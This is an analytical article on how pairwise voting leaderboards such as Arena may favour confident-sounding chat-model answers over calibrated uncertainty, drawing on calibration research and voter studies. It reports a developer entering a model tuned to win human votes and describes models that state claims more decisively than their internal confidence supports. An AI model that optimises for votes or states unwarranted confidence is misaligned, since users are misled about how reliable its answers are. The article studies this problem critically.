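# How pairwise preference leaderboards select against epistemic humility in chat models

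## How pairwise leaderboards rank chat models

A pairwise preference leaderboard is a public ranking of chat models, the language models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A visitor to the leaderboard's website types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better answer. The site's operators then use a statistical model to turn many such choices into one score for each chat model. The best-known leaderboard is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena.

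Most older tests of language models grade answers against an answer key. Arena's chat ranking has no key and relies entirely on voters' preferences. A voter may prefer an answer because it is right, because it is clear, or because it sounds well informed. Critics therefore charge that such leaderboards select against epistemic humility, which means expressing no more confidence than the evidence supports and admitting when one does not know.

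### Arena's origins and business

LMSYS, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, started Arena in 2023. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that the group built it because questions from fixed tests leak into training data over time, and because much of what people ask a chat model has no single correct answer. Voting began in April 2023, and by January 2024 about 90,000 users had cast some 240,000 votes on more than 50 models. The conversations were in over 100 languages, although 77% were in English.

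The founders turned the project into a company in April 2025, according to The Next Web (2026), which calls the leaderboard the "de facto scorecard" for the most advanced models. A high place on Arena matters to developers because it comes from strangers who did not know whose model they were voting for, whereas any company can publish flattering test results of its own. Developers are also among Arena's customers, since the company earns its income by selling evaluations to AI labs and other businesses, according to its *FAQ*.

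In a June 2026 letter to users, *$100M in eight months*, Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, reported more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors. Annualized revenue had passed $100 million within eight months of the paid service's launch. In October 2026, investors put in another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

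Those 82 million votes cover images, video, code and search as well as chat. For text chat alone, Arena (2026) listed 427 models and 9,241,799 votes on November 22, 2026. The company has also begun to publish rankings that do not use preference votes, including an Alignment Index for AI agents. But the text leaderboard still works much as it did at Berkeley.

### One battle, from prompt to vote

Suppose a user wants to know who designed an old bridge in her town. The site sends her question to two models and shows their answers side by side without naming the models. Answer A names an engineer, while Answer B names the same engineer but says "probably" and adds that sources on the bridge are thin. If she can't decide between them, she can keep chatting with the same two models until she can.

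The user then has four options: A is better, B is better, a tie, or both are bad. LMArena describes the last as the choice for responses that "aren't up to your standards". Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026) explains that after the vote, the site reveals which models wrote the answers and draws new models for the next round. The names stay hidden until then because a user who knew them might vote for the brand. For the same reason, Arena's official ranking excludes votes cast with the names visible, and Chiang and colleagues filtered out conversations that contained the name of a model or its maker.

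Chiang and colleagues deliberately kept the ballot simple, since it is hard to hold a large crowd to one grading rubric and much easier to ask each person which of two answers they prefer. But the ballot doesn't record the reason for a choice, so a vote for answer A looks the same whether the voter checked the facts or just liked the firmer tone.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) allows extra battles for new and leading models, so pairings are not entirely random. At least one model in each battle must be publicly available, but the other may be an unreleased model under a codename. A model needs at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, before its score appears. Since May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the ranking has also used votes from ordinary one-model chat sessions, 10% of which the site converts into battles between two randomly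 chosen models. Arena keeps only votes for A or B from these converted sessions.

### From votes to scores

A plain win rate would mislead, because a model that happened to meet weak opponents would look strong. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each chat model a single number, its strength, and assumes that the difference between two strengths fixes the chance that one model beats the other. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

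P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

If two models have equal strengths, A's probability of winning is one half, and it approaches 1 as a rises further above b. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, write the same statistical model as a ratio, which works like a lottery. Each chat model holds e^strength tickets, and its chance of winning a battle is its share of the two models' tickets. If A holds three tickets and B holds one, A wins 75% of the time.

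To find the strengths, Arena runs a logistic regression on all the votes together. Each vote becomes a row of data with +1 in the column for model A, −1 in the column for model B and 0 in every other column. The outcome h is 1 if A won and 0 if B won. Any candidate set of strengths yields a predicted probability p that A wins that battle, and the row then adds a penalty of

−[h log p + (1 − h) log(1 − p)]

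A win that was 90% likely under the strengths adds a penalty of 0.11, and a win that was 10% likely adds 2.30. The fitted strengths are those with the smallest total penalty. Chiang and colleagues also divide each penalty by the probability with which the site picked that pair, so that frequently drawn pairs do not dominate the result. The scores of two models that have never been paired can still be compared, because the models have opponents in common.

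The formula assigns no probability to ties. Arena's original method counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. Ameli and colleagues tested two standard extensions of the formula that allow for ties and found errors of more than 10% on the tied battles. A "both are bad" vote is even harder to accommodate. Strengths have meaning only relative to each other, so a single vote can't lower one model without raising the other, and a user who rejects two confidently invented answers can't mark down both models.

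Until December 2023, the leaderboard used Elo ratings, the chess system, and updated them after every battle. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil point out in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that such online ratings adapt when players change but never settle on a final value. The Bradley-Terry fit that replaced them does settle if each model's strength stays fixed. For that reason, when LMSYS explained the switch in its post *Chatbot Arena* (2023), it also announced separate entries for the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, whose votes it had previously pooled.

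The published scores still look like chess ratings because Angelopoulos and colleagues multiply the strengths by 400 and add 1,000, a step they call purely cosmetic. When strengths are expressed as base-10 logarithms of the odds, a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning a vote. A model that wins a share p of its votes against another leads it by 400 × log10(p / (1 − p)) points.

| Share of votes won | Odds | Lead in Arena score |
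|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.04 to 1 | 7 |
| 55% | 1.22 to 1 | 35 |
| 59% | 1.44 to 1 | 63 |
| 70% | 2.33 to 1 | 147 |
| 91% | 10 to 1 | 400 |

On Arena's text leaderboard of November 22, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, seven more than the runner-up. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 was fifteenth with 1,493, 34 points behind the leader. For a gap of that size, the formula predicts that voters would choose the leader only about 55 times in 100. A stylistic habit that wins 55% of votes between otherwise equal models would therefore be enough to lift a model from fifteenth place to roughly first.

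### Random error and shared bias

Every score has some random error, because a different sample of users would have voted a little differently. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the public release of the ranking code, includes a short example that fits the ranking model to about 140,000 battles and prints the ten highest scores, each with a 95% confidence interval. Over many repeated samples of votes, intervals calculated this way would contain the true score 95% of the time. Arena converts these intervals into a "rank spread" for each model. The best rank a model could hold depends on how many rivals have intervals entirely above its own, and the worst rank depends on how many have intervals that extend above its lower end. When two spreads overlap, the models count as tied.

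This error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so four times as many votes cut the interval's width in half. But the interval narrows around whatever voters prefer, including any shared taste unrelated to accuracy.

Suppose two models are equally accurate and voters choose the more confident one 55% of the time. After 1,000 battles, its estimated lead would be about 35 points, give or take 22. After 100,000 battles, the margin of error would shrink to about 2 points, but the estimated lead would still be about 35. If the score were meant to measure accuracy, the correct lead would be zero, and the extra votes would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

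Since September 2025, according to its changelog, Arena has removed votes from users whose voting patterns are statistically anomalous, but this filter does not correct for a preference that most voters share. Chiang and colleagues found that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters. This is good evidence that voters were not clicking carelessly, but the two groups would also agree if they had the same taste.

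A leaderboard can correct for a bias that its staff identify and measure. When Arena began to count battles from ordinary chat sessions in May 2026, its staff noticed that voters in them favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the earlier turns of the chat. They added a term for each bias to the regression to keep the two effects out of the models' estimated strengths. Style control applies the same technique to length and formatting. These corrections are feasible because Arena can observe which side an answer was on, who made the model, and how the text was formatted and how long it was. A correction for unwarranted confidence would need a measure of how sure each answer sounds and a judgment of whether it was right, and the votes do not show whether an answer was right.

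### The charge in four premises

The charge against pairwise leaderboards combines four claims, and any of them could turn out to be false while the others hold.

1. When two answers are equally accurate, voters favour the more confident one. In the bridge example, answer A would win more often than answer B although both name the same engineer.
2. Voters often miss confident errors. If they reliably caught them, a model would lose votes whenever it was sure and wrong, and sounding sure would pay only where the model had good grounds.
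3. The ranking keeps this bias. For that to be true, the corrections in the regression must fail to remove it, and models must also differ in how sure they sound. If they all sounded equally sure, the voters' taste would have no effect on the order.
4. Developers select and train models on the ranking or on similar votes. Otherwise the leaderboard would be a flawed measuring instrument with little effect on the models themselves.

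Arena's own documents show that votes can feed back into model development. The company's leaderboard policy allows developers to test several variants of an unreleased model, and Arena gives them conversation data from those tests to help them improve it. Community feedback "directly influences" how developers build and refine new models, according to Arena's *How It Works*. In July 2026, the company also began to rank models with reward models, which are trained on human preferences to score answers. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) describes them as based on millions of real user preferences.

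At least one developer has entered a model tuned to win votes. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 on the leaderboard. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles in response to questions from users. It said at the time that Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

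## Calibrated uncertainty, and how it differs from hedging, refusing and sounding modest

In the bridge example, only answer B includes the word "probably". Whether that makes B the better answer depends on how often its model is right when it uses the word. If the model is nearly always right, "probably" creates needless doubt, and a voter who picks the firmer answer has chosen well. Counting hedges is therefore not enough to show that leaderboards select against good uncertainty. We also need to check how often the hedged answers are right.

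### Calibration and resolution

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy. Of the claims it makes with 80% confidence, 80% should be right.

| Model | Stated confidence | Claims | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80% | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| X | 40% | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| Y | 60% | 10 | 6 | 60% |

Both models are perfectly calibrated here, although in practice ten claims are too few to establish a model's calibration. But X is far more useful because its reader knows which five claims to check first, while Y's reader learns only that about four of the ten are wrong.

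Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They group claims by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

error = sum over groups of (claims in group / all claims) × |accuracy − average confidence|

X and Y both have a calibration error of 0. A model that made the same ten claims at 95% confidence would have an error of 0.35. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) proves that a model that, like Y, attaches its overall accuracy to every answer always has zero calibration error, however inaccurate it is.

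Y lacks resolution, the ability to tell likely truths from likely errors, which machine-learning researchers more often call discrimination. To measure it, they pair each right claim with each wrong one and calculate the share of pairs in which the right claim has the higher confidence, counting ties as half. This share, the AUROC, is 0.5 for Y, which is no better than chance. X's ten claims form 24 such pairs and give an AUROC of 0.71. That score is realistic, since *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reports that confidence signals from language models mostly score between 0.70 and 0.85 on factual questions.

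Calibration can improve while resolution gets worse. Matta and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-70B with a version trained further on human preferences. Root-mean-square calibration error fell from 0.365 to 0.325, but AUROC also fell, from 0.591 to 0.498. The comparison used only 200 questions per task, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

A model can become better calibrated without knowing more. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to state its confidence after each answer. Its accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 35.8%, while its calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049. The share of its wrong answers given with confidence above 70% fell from 89% to 4%.

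### Is calibration too weak a test?

Matta and colleagues have two further objections to calibration as the main criterion. One is that a model's calibration depends on which questions it is asked. A model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer may be right on 90% of history questions and 30% of medical ones. It is perfectly calibrated on an even mixture of the two, but a patient who trusts its 60% will be badly misled.

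They also object that calibration does not test whether a model's confidences are consistent with one another, as probabilities must be. To answer "Where was the designer of this bridge born?", a model has to identify the designer and then the birthplace. If the user supplies the designer's name, only the birthplace remains, so the model's confidence should stay the same or rise.

Matta and colleagues asked a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model two-step questions of this kind. They sampled 16 answers to each question and used the share that agreed as the measure of the model's confidence. On 31% of the questions, confidence was lower when the model already had the answer to the first step. In a separate test, rewording a question without changing its meaning shifted confidence by 16 percentage points on average.

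When the same model stated a percentage, it broke the two-step rule on only 4.9% of questions. That rate was low because the model claimed near-certainty almost every time, which can make a model look consistent even when it is badly calibrated. Its calibration error was 0.778.

Matta and colleagues acknowledge that the 31% figure could mean either that the model's beliefs are incoherent or that agreement between samples is a poor measure of belief. They also overstate one result. They write in their summary that common interventions leave such violations unchanged, but asking a small Llama model to think step by step cut one kind of inconsistency by 41%. Still, the basic argument is sound. Trustworthy confidence requires calibration, but a calibrated model can still give its users little help. Resolution is the most important addition for someone reading a single chat answer, while coherence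 matters more when the reader combines several claims.

### Stated confidence and internal confidence

Calibration compares a model's words with the world. Faithfulness compares them with the model's own internal confidence, which researchers usually estimate by asking the same question many times. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, sampled 20 extra answers and measured how far they supported each claim in the original answer. A second language model rated how decisively the original answer had worded the claim. The faithfulness of an answer is then

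1 − average of |decisiveness − internal confidence|

Suppose a model states without hedging that a bridge opened in 1889, so its decisiveness is 1, but only 8 of the 20 extra answers agree. Its internal confidence is 0.4, and its faithfulness score is also 0.4. If all 20 had agreed, the score would be 1, even if the bridge had opened in 1902. Yona and colleagues call such confident errors "honest mistakes", and only better knowledge can fix them.

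The opposite failure is also possible. Model Y could be calibrated at 60% even though its sampled answers agreed completely on some questions and varied widely on others. Its stated confidence would then leave out information useful to readers.

*MetaFaith* tested 16 models on ten datasets, averaging the faithfulness scores evenly across levels of internal confidence. Without instructions to express uncertainty, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54, about the same as random decisiveness would score, or worse. They often gave highly decisive answers even when their sampled answers disagreed widely. With the best of several simple prompts for each dataset, the averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62. Two techniques meant to match confidence to accuracy made faithfulness much worse, which is good evidence that the two goals differ in practice as well as in theory.

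These were models from 2024 and early 2025, and training can help models express uncertainty more faithfully. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for stating confidence that matched their internal confidence. This improved faithfulness without reducing accuracy.

Yona and colleagues favour faithfulness as a goal because it is achievable. A model can report that its answers are unstable even when it cannot identify which one is true. This makes faithfulness a sensible target for developers, but readers want to know whether an answer is right, and an answer can faithfully reflect the model's confidence and still be wrong.

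### Six hard cases

These distinctions help to sort out answers that people often lump together as humble or arrogant.

| Case | Example | Is a voter right to dislike it? |
|---|---|---|
| Blanket disclaimer | "As an AI, I may be wrong", on every answer | Yes |
| Hedge on a known fact | "Paris is probably the capital of France" | Yes |
| Abstention | "I don't know who designed the bridge" | Only if the model had a useful guess |
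| Safety refusal | "I can't help you pick that lock" | Perhaps, but for reasons unrelated to uncertainty |
| Warranted flat answer | "Paris is the capital of France" | No |
| Humble tone, false claim | "I'm happy to be corrected, but Australia's capital is Sydney" | Yes |

Like model Y, the blanket disclaimer can't help a reader tell true answers from false ones, because it appears with both.

"Paris is probably the capital of France" is humble in the strict sense that it claims no more than the evidence supports, but it is badly calibrated. A model that attaches "probably" to claims it almost never gets wrong understates its confidence, and its readers will waste time checking those claims or learn to ignore the word. The calibrated answer here omits "probably", and a voter who prefers it is not rewarding arrogance.

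Abstention is harder to judge because it can discard correct answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong on 25% of questions. With an AUROC of 0.71, the model had to give up 52% of its correct answers to reduce its error rate to 5% by abstaining. Even with an AUROC of 0.85, it would lose about 28%. They suggest that the model should instead give its uncertain answers with a suitable hedge. A user who votes against "I don't know" may therefore be objecting to a real loss. But "I don't know" is better than an invented answer when the model's best guess is nearly worthless, and the voter usually can't tell whether it is.

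A safety refusal can use almost the same words as an abstention, but the model may have a good answer that its developer's policy stops it from giving. Votes against refusals are therefore not evidence that voters prefer confident answers, and researchers who count refusals as humility will get misleading results.

In the Sydney example, "I'm happy to be corrected" is polite but doesn't lower the stated confidence, whereas "It might be Sydney, but I'm not sure" does. The second answer is still wrong, and a voter may reasonably prefer one that says Canberra. But it doesn't show that the model is badly calibrated, because a calibrated model should often be wrong when it says it is unsure, as Model X was on three of the five claims it made at 40% confidence.

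Voters thus have good reason to reject much of the language that merely sounds modest, so a finding that they dislike hedges would not by itself show that leaderboards select against epistemic humility. Showing that would require evidence that voters reject hedges and abstentions even when the model's accuracy justifies them.

### Do models' hedges mean anything?

A hedge is useful if answers containing it are right at a consistent rate, even if the model uses the phrase differently from most people. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) tested this with seven models, including GPT-4o, on seven datasets. The study measured how often answers containing each phrase were right. If answers with "fairly certain" were right 80% of the time, for instance, the phrase was taken to mean 80% confidence.

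On new questions from the same dataset, these values missed the actual accuracy by 8 percentage points on average. On other datasets the average error was 18 points, slightly worse than when the models stated a percentage. Even a model's ranking of its phrases changed between datasets, with an average correlation of only 0.21, where 1 would mean the same order every time.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, ran a similar test against internal confidence instead of accuracy. They used 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11 datasets. The models' average errors ranged from 0.08 to 0.16 within a dataset and from 0.12 to 0.29 across datasets. The two Gemini 3 models had the smallest errors within a dataset, but this is less impressive than it looks because their confidence also differed least from one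 phrase to another.

When Liu and Cohan counted "no hedge" as one of the phrases, the rankings were much more stable than in the earlier experiment, with correlations of 0.68 or higher for most models. Without it, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for the largest Qwen model, though one small Qwen model showed no drop. For most models, then, whether they hedge is meaningful, but the choice between "probably" and "I think" is much less so.

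Both teams told the models to mark their uncertainty. Without such instructions, the models in *MetaFaith* answered decisively, so ordinary chats may contain few hedges to interpret.

### How readers interpret hedges across languages

Even a hedge used consistently can fail if readers interpret it differently. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, showed native speakers of seven languages answers that expressed varying degrees of certainty. They asked the speakers for the lowest and highest probability of being correct that the AI seemed to assign to each answer. The average range was 23 percentage points wide in English and 29 in Hindi, so even a single reader takes a hedge to mean a wide range of probabilities.

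Readings also differed between languages. Italian and Hindi speakers saw more confidence in the weakest expressions than most other groups did, and Japanese speakers saw less confidence in the strongest. Some of this difference may come from the phrases themselves, since GPT-5 mini wrote them separately in each language.

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, studied how people respond to such phrases. They recruited 45 speakers each of French, German and Japanese, all of whom also spoke English. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in their other language. Each question came with only the opening of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's", and participants chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer themselves.

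When the opening expressed strong certainty, people relied on it 66% of the time in English, 62% in German, 55% in French and 79% in Japanese. Weak hedges also put people off less in Japanese than in English. Models hedge more in Japanese, however. When Rathi and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to express its confidence, 59% of its Japanese expressions were weak, compared with about 4% in English. Japanese readers discounted the extra hedging, so it did not make them safer.

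Rathi and colleagues estimated the danger by multiplying the rate at which people relied on strongly worded answers by the rate at which those answers were wrong. For GPT-4o, this gave 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. These estimates are rough because the error rates come from multiple-choice exam questions and the reliance rates from geography trivia.

These results do not necessarily conflict with those of Terranova and colleagues, whose Japanese speakers saw less confidence in strong wording. A reader can notice that a phrase sounds less than certain and still act on it, especially in a language where polite speakers routinely hedge.

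Rathi and colleagues also note that people tend to rely on plain answers, which express neither confidence nor doubt, even more than on answers that claim certainty. A model can therefore gain readers' trust just by leaving out hedges.

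## Why a vote between two answers rarely rewards calibration

Suppose the engineer's name in the bridge example is 70% likely to be right. Answer B, which says "probably", is then better calibrated than answer A, which states the same name without qualification. Whether B also wins the vote depends on how many voters know who designed the bridge and how those voters choose.

### The flat answer's chance of winning

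Both answers make the same claim, which is true with probability p. A share v of voters know whether it is true by the time they vote, because they knew already or because they looked it up. Three win rates describe how people then choose:

- c is the flat answer's win rate among voters who do not know whether the claim is true.
- a is its win rate among voters who know that the claim is true.
- e is its win rate among voters who know that the claim is false.

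Adding up the groups gives the flat answer's overall chance of winning:

W = (1 − v)c + v[pa + (1 − p)e]

Let p = 0.7, c = 0.6, a = 0.7 and e = 0.2. These values are illustrative, not measured. Under these assumptions, voters who don't know the answer slightly prefer the firmer wording. Voters who know the name is right prefer it more strongly, because "probably" adds nothing for them. Voters who know the name is wrong mostly prefer the answer that expressed some doubt.

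With these numbers, the term in square brackets equals 0.55. If one voter in five knows the truth, the flat answer wins 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 59% of the votes. If every voter knows the truth, it still wins 55%.

Checking the facts does little to help a hedged answer win. Suppose an answer names the person who "probably" designed a bridge, with 70% confidence. A voter who looks up the bridge learns who designed it, but not whether 70% was the right level of confidence, because calibration shows only across many claims and each voter judges one. If the 70% is well calibrated, the name is right seven times in ten, and in those cases the "probably" looks timid.

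When every voter knows the truth, the two answers draw level at

p* = (0.5 − e) / (a − e)

which is 0.6 here. The hedge wins only if the claim is less than 60% likely to be true. If half the voters know the truth, the claim has to be less than 40% likely. If fewer than a quarter know, the flat answer wins even when the claim is certain to be false.

The table shows how the flat answer's share of the votes changes when one assumed number changes and the rest stay the same.

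| Change | 20% of voters know | 50% know | All know |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0% | 57.5% | 55.0% |
| Claim 50% likely (p = 0.5) | 57.0% | 52.5% | 45.0% |
| Claim 90% likely (p = 0.9) | 61.0% | 62.5% | 65.0% |
| Uninformed voters indifferent (c = 0.5) | 51.0% | 52.5% | 55.0% |
| Uninformed voters prefer the hedge (c = 0.45) | 47.0% | 50.0% | 55.0% |
| Weaker taste for a correct flat answer (a = 0.6) | 57.6% | 54.0% | 48.0% |
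| No mercy for a known error (e = 0) | 57.8% | 54.5% | 49.0% |

When few voters know the truth, the result depends almost entirely on c. If uninformed voters mildly preferred the hedge, it would win 53% of the votes at v = 0.2, and leaderboards would not select against hedging on claims like this one. Better-informed voters would then reduce the hedge's share, since people who know the truth favour the flat answer whenever the claim is more than 60% likely.

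The same arithmetic applies to a whole model. Suppose the calibrated Model X makes five claims at 80% confidence and five at 40%, a rival makes the same ten claims without hedges, and voters treat all of X's hedges alike. If one voter in five is informed, the rival wins 60% of the votes on the 80% claims and 56% on the 40% claims, which gives it a lead of about 56 points in Arena score. If every voter is informed, the rival's losses on the 40% claims exactly cancel its gains on the 80% claims, so the two models tie even though only X gave its readers any warning.

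In practice, the lead would be smaller, because many prompts don't call for factual claims. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) fact-checked a sample of 50 conversations and found only 12 responses that contained factual claims. If a quarter of battles depended on an uncertain claim and the rest were even, a 59% win rate in that quarter would become 52% overall. That is still a lead of about 16 points, more than twice the gap between the top two models on Arena's text leaderboard in November.

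Abstention does worse than hedging. A voter who knows that a guess was right will almost always prefer it to "I don't know", so a, the probability of that preference, might be 0.95 instead of 0.7. Even if every voter were informed, guessing would beat abstaining whenever the guess is more than 40% likely to be right. Exams that give no marks for a blank create much the same incentive.

### How heavily a vote can punish an error

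The hedge wins only narrowly at best, even if, as defenders of voting can argue, voters who catch a confident error punish it severely. Severe punishment means a lower e in the formula, and the last row of the table uses the lowest possible value, where every voter who knows the name is wrong votes against the flat answer. The hedge then wins only if more than 91% of voters know the truth, and if all of them do, it wins by 51% to 49%.

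Setting e to zero also gives the highest possible threshold, p* = 0.5/a. With a at 0.7, any claim more than 71% likely to be true does better without a hedge, however harshly voters treat errors. For "probably" to help on a claim that is 90% likely, voters who know the claim is true would have to choose the flat answer less than 56% of the time, which would make them almost indifferent to a hedge they can see was unnecessary.

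A pairwise vote limits how much voters can penalize a bad answer, because a furious voter's ballot counts the same as a mildly disappointed one's. In ordinary life, an adviser who is confidently wrong also loses the client's trust and later business. Arena's voters cannot penalize a model this way, because every battle uses newly drawn, unnamed models.

Many voters who discover the error may choose "both are bad" instead of the hedge, which is sensible because both answers name the wrong engineer. If half of the voters who know the name is wrong do this, and the ranking counts their votes as half a win for each side, as Arena's original method did with ties, e rises from 0.2 to 0.35. With every voter informed, the flat answer's share then rises from 55% to almost 60%.

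Some evidence suggests that stricter voters do use the ballot this way. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. In 14 pairs that were often compared in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The same voters became harsher over time, and people who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote.

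The extra rejections replaced votes for one model or the other, while the share of ties stayed the same. In 2024, when most of the voting took place, the stronger model's share of the remaining decisive votes showed no trend. Voters had raised their standards, but the models' relative standing had not changed. This pattern suggests that a more demanding public would not by itself raise better-calibrated models in a pairwise ranking. The vote log contains no prompts or answers, so Chen and colleagues could not test whether factual errors caused the extra rejections.

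### Votes on deliberately flawed answers

The most direct evidence of how large v is in practice comes from *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023). Wu and Aji planted errors in answers and asked people to choose between them. They took 40 questions that needed no special expertise and had GPT-4 write 12 versions of the answer to each. Some versions were correct, some contained factual errors, and some contained spelling or grammatical mistakes. Each kind came in a long form of about 100 words and a short form of about 50. They checked the answers by hand and edited those in which GPT-4 had failed to make the requested mistakes.

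A minor error was typically an invented name or a wrong number. Major errors were much more obvious. For example, one answer to a question about how to deal with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

The crowd was 377 experienced workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Together they judged all 5,280 comparisons, and each had to wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice. Twenty people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country judged a sample of 200 comparisons. Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, which can be used to calculate how often each group would prefer the correct long answer to a given rival.

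| Rival to the correct long answer | Correct answer's win rate, crowd | Correct answer's win rate, experts |
|---|---|---|
| Long, one minor error | 52% | 54% |
| Long, about three minor errors | 58% | 69% |
| Long, about three major errors | 59% | 83% |
| Short, no errors | 67% | 68% |

The crowd thus penalised brevity more than major errors, such as advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day. Its ratings imply that a long answer with major errors would beat a short correct one 58% of the time, whereas the experts' ratings imply that the short correct one would win 69% of the time. The experts' figures are less certain, because each version appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons.

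These win rates allow a rough estimate of v. If voters who notice an error always choose the correct answer and the rest split evenly, a 59% win rate means that about 19% of the crowd's votes reflected the major errors, close to the one in five assumed earlier. For the experts, the figure is about 65%. But the wrong engineer's name is a single minor error, and the estimate for a single minor error is only 5% for the crowd and 7% for the experts. If some voters noticed an error and preferred the flawed answer anyway, the true shares would be higher.

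Asking the crowd workers about accuracy alone barely helped. They still rated short correct answers and short answers full of major errors almost equally, which makes it harder to argue that they saw the errors but cared more about something else. However, unlike Arena voters, who wanted answers to their own questions, these workers were paid to judge answers to questions they had not asked.

### What Surge AI's audit adds

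Critics of Arena's votes often cite an audit by Surge AI, which reports that it disagreed with 52% of the 500 votes it reviewed. Surge AI sells human evaluation of AI models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that free public voting is unreliable.

In two of Surge AI's examples, the voter clearly chose the wrong answer. In one, the winning answer misplaced a line that Dorothy speaks in *The Wizard of Oz*, while the losing answer placed it correctly. In the other, the winning answer included the false claim that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area. Surge AI attributes that vote to the wrong answer looking more confident, but this is a guess because the ballot doesn't record reasons.

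The 52% figure is much weaker evidence than the examples. In its post, the company calls these votes wrong but doesn't explain how staff chose the 500 votes, who reviewed them, whether the reviewers knew which answer had won, or how they counted ties. It also doesn't give the share of disagreements that involved facts. Any two judges choosing among several options will normally disagree on some cases. Wu and Aji cite earlier work in which language models and human voters agreed on only about 60% of comparisons when ties were counted. The audit shows that Arena voters sometimes choose false answers over true ones, but not how often.

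Surge AI also asserts that voters skim for two seconds and are "not even trying", but it offers no timing data. *RSI Arena* (2026) ran a smaller but similar voting site for four days, at a language-model conference and online, and mixed in battles where one answer was off-topic. Voters passed 100 of these 102 checks, and 161 of 167 in a second round. Visitors to a research conference are probably more attentive than most people, but the result suggests that volunteers can read what they vote on. However, an off-topic answer is obvious to anyone who reads it, unlike a wrong engineer's name.

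### Questions from the voter's own work

A better defence of Arena is that its voters write their own prompts, often about subjects they know. A programmer can run the code, and a nurse may spot a wrong dose. LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories* found that about 28% of prompts were about software, 25% writing and language, and 17% the sciences. It classified roughly 5.5% of all prompts as expert-level.

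On those expert prompts, the scores of the top 30 models spanned 84 points, compared with 56 in random samples of the same number of votes. The spread may be wider because expert voters are better at telling good answers from bad ones, or because harder questions expose larger differences between the models.

The expert label is also weak evidence of what the voter knows. A language model assigned it from the wording of the prompt alone, and people usually ask a question because they don't know the answer. Someone can ask a precise question about bridge engineering without knowing who designed this bridge. Even if everyone who wrote an expert prompt knew the truth, and one in five of the other voters did, v would rise only from 20% to 24%, and the flat answer's share in the first example would fall from 59.0% to 58.8%.

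Software is the most promising exception, since it makes up a much larger share of prompts and users can often test the result. A hedge about whether a program works could help an answer win if the user runs the program before voting.

The conversations in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* include both kinds of voter. One user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it invented something. But of the 12 responses with factual claims, nine contained at least one error, most of them plausible, such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book by a real author. Users did not always notice, and in two cases they picked the option with the most mistakes. Another user dismissed accurate answers about the safety of COVID vaccines as propaganda. The sample is tiny, but that last case shows that the simple formula leaves out voters who are sure of something false.

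### Judging an answer by reading it

Voters who don't know a subject might still be able to tell from the text whether an answer is reliable. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people do this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed 301 American participants 40 questions each, with a model's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. Some participants saw multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o.

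People who read the models' default explanations generally overestimated the answers' accuracy. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.60 for all three models, where 0.5 is chance. The models' internal confidence in the same answers had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78, so it contained useful information about likely errors that was missing from the explanations.

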